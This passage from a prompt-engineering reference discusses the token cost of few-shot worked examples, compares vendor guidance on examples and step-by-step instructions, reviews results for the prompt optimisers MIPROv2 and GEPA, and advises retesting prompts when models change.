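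The number of tokens that examples add is easy to estimate. The worked example about the baker, from the start of this reference, has about 200 characters. Google's *Prompt design strategies* puts a token at about four characters, which gives 50 tokens, although arithmetic usually takes somewhat more. Eight such examples add roughly 400 to 600 tokens to every call, or 400 to 600 million over a million calls. The R1 solutions that Wang and colleagues retrieved for AIME were much longer, averaging about 6,900 tokens, so eight would add about 55,000.

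Model developers charge less for text that stays the same from call to call, because their systems can store the processed version. OpenAI therefore advises putting reused material at the start of the prompt. The discount makes a fixed set of examples cheaper, but the examples still take up the same space, and it doesn't help much when software picks new examples for each question. A fair comparison counts output as well as input, since examples can shorten or lengthen the thinking phase.

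### What the developers advise

The leading developers give different advice in their own documentation:

| Developer | Examples | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A diverse handful in the general guide, no advice in the GPT-6.2 guide | High-level guidance for reasoning models in the general guide, no advice in the GPT-6.2 guide |
| Anthropic | A few relevant and varied examples, including for models that think | A general request to think thoroughly, in preference to a prescribed plan |
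| Google | Always include some, but not too many | Usually unnecessary for Gemini 2.5 and 3 |
| DeepSeek | One for JSON, a structured data format, but no advice on reasoning with V4 | No advice for V4 |

Google goes furthest in favour of examples, recommending them for every prompt and suggesting that clear examples can even replace instructions. But Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* tells users to always add clear instructions. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* adds that examples can make thinking models more accurate. Its illustration doesn't support this claim, since the model names the Amazon as the world's longest river, while most reference works give the Nile.

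Google's advice on written reasoning steps is less consistent. Google says Gemini 3 thinks automatically and generally doesn't need to be asked to lay out its reasoning, but its sample prompt for the same models ends with a reminder to think step by step.

Anthropic's advice addresses worked examples most directly. In its guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends presenting each example as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, and says that such examples shape the model's own thinking. An older Anthropic page recommended three to five examples and included the claim that "More examples = better performance". The current guide recommends "a few" and omits that claim.

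Anthropic has changed its position on giving models examples of how to use a tool. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026), Thariq Shihipar writes that such examples now restrict the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. This is compatible with the advice on worked examples, because a fixed output format has one right form, which an example shows well, while a tool may have many good uses.

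OpenAI's advice used to be more specific. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI told users of its early reasoning models to avoid "think step by step", and to start without examples and add them only if needed. DeepSeek's position is also unclear. It warned that examples make R1 worse, but the V4 documentation doesn't repeat the warning. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek included "Please reason step by step" in its R1 settings for mathematics, which are reproduced in the forum post *DeepSeek官方刚在X上分享了DeepSeek-R1最佳实践*. In *JSON Output*, DeepSeek asks V4 users for an example of the answer's format, not of the reasoning.

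None of these guides reports accuracy with and without worked examples. The closest is Anthropic's report that it removed over 80% of the built-in prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. But Anthropic published no scores, and it cut rules and repetition along with examples. The guides are a useful list of things to try, and their disagreements are a good reason to run a test.

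### Software that writes the prompt

Prompt optimisers automate part of this work by proposing prompts, testing them and keeping the best. MIPROv2 is a widely used one. According to *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), it collects examples from runs in which the model succeeded, has a model write candidate instructions, and then tries combinations of the two, using a statistical model of the scores so far to choose what to try next. In its most thorough setting, MIPROv2 proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, which makes 324 combinations for a single prompt, according to *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026).

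GEPA concentrates on the instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that runs until it has used up its budget:

1. Choose one of the prompts found so far. GEPA favours prompts that score best on many individual questions, even if their average isn't the highest.
2. Run it on a small batch of questions and collect the model's reasoning, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages.
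3. Have a language model read this material and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it scores higher than the old one, keep it and test it on a separate set of selection questions.

GEPA keeps prompts that do well on only some questions, because a later rewrite may build on ideas in them. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection questions.

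Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA raised scores by 13% overall, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, and beat MIPROv2 by 12 percentage points on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so that lead amounts to fewer than four problems, and the result across all six tasks is stronger evidence. It suggests that good instructions can help more than examples, but GEPA also searches differently and learns from written feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. GEPA's instructions can also contain short illustrations.

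Later results are mixed. With starting prompts that left out important details, *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* reports higher accuracy for MIPROv2 in three of four settings:

| Setting | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 87.7% | 86.4% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 33.9% | 37.8% | 34.1% |

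Some of GEPA's gains come from changing how answers are formatted. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, with a paired p-value of 0.0047. A prompt written by hand raised it by 2.0 points, which wasn't significant. GEPA's prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular way, so answers that had narrowly failed to match the reference now matched it. These instructions have some of the same effect as the format instruction in the four-prompt test. The result comes from one run of the optimiser, and another run might produce a better or worse prompt.

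Optimised instructions can also be longer than a set of examples. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to optimise the prompt of a model that reviews another model's tool use. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points on one set of tests and 2.8 on another.

With a small computing budget, an optimiser may fail to improve the prompt it starts with. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which introduces a newer optimiser called BudgetAPO, tested several optimisers on questions that each came with ten passages, only two of them relevant. GEPA and an older optimiser, OPRO, both returned their five-word starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." MIPROv2 wrote a 60-word prompt that scored 47.4%. The unchanged prompt scored 50.2% in GEPA's run and 49.7% in OPRO's, so the same prompt's score varied by half a point between runs.

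Choosing the best of many prompts also favours those that scored well by luck. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and chance affects each score independently, the best score on a 200-question test will be about 84% on average. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this bias. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses three sets: one to find mistakes and rewrite the prompt, one to choose between versions, and one only for the final score. Prompts adjusted by hand also need a separate set for the final score.

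### When the model changes

A prompt that passed such a test may fail on the next model. The new model may already do what the examples taught the old one to do, or it may follow instructions more literally. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can be more sensitive to information in its context than earlier models, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and unclear or conflicting guidance may make it stop early. Anthropic generally recommends asking a model to check its answer, but advises removing that request for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and may check too much if asked.

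The software around the model also changes. Kojima and colleagues placed "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, but Claude models since the 4.6 generation reject requests that supply the start of the final answer. From GPT-6.2 on, one of OpenAI's interfaces puts the contents of its main instructions field after the user's input instead of before it, so worked examples kept in that field would follow the question even if the developer hadn't edited the prompt. DeepSeek recommended a temperature of about 0.6 for R1 and recommends 1.0 for running V4 locally.

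OpenAI therefore recommends keeping an application on one dated version of a model and having a set of tests to run before any upgrade. For the move to GPT-5.5, it advised starting over with the smallest prompt that works and adding to it only when tests show a need. For worked examples, this means starting with only the format instruction. The old test questions can be reused if they're still hard enough, and comparing the prompt with and without the examples is enough to decide whether to keep them.
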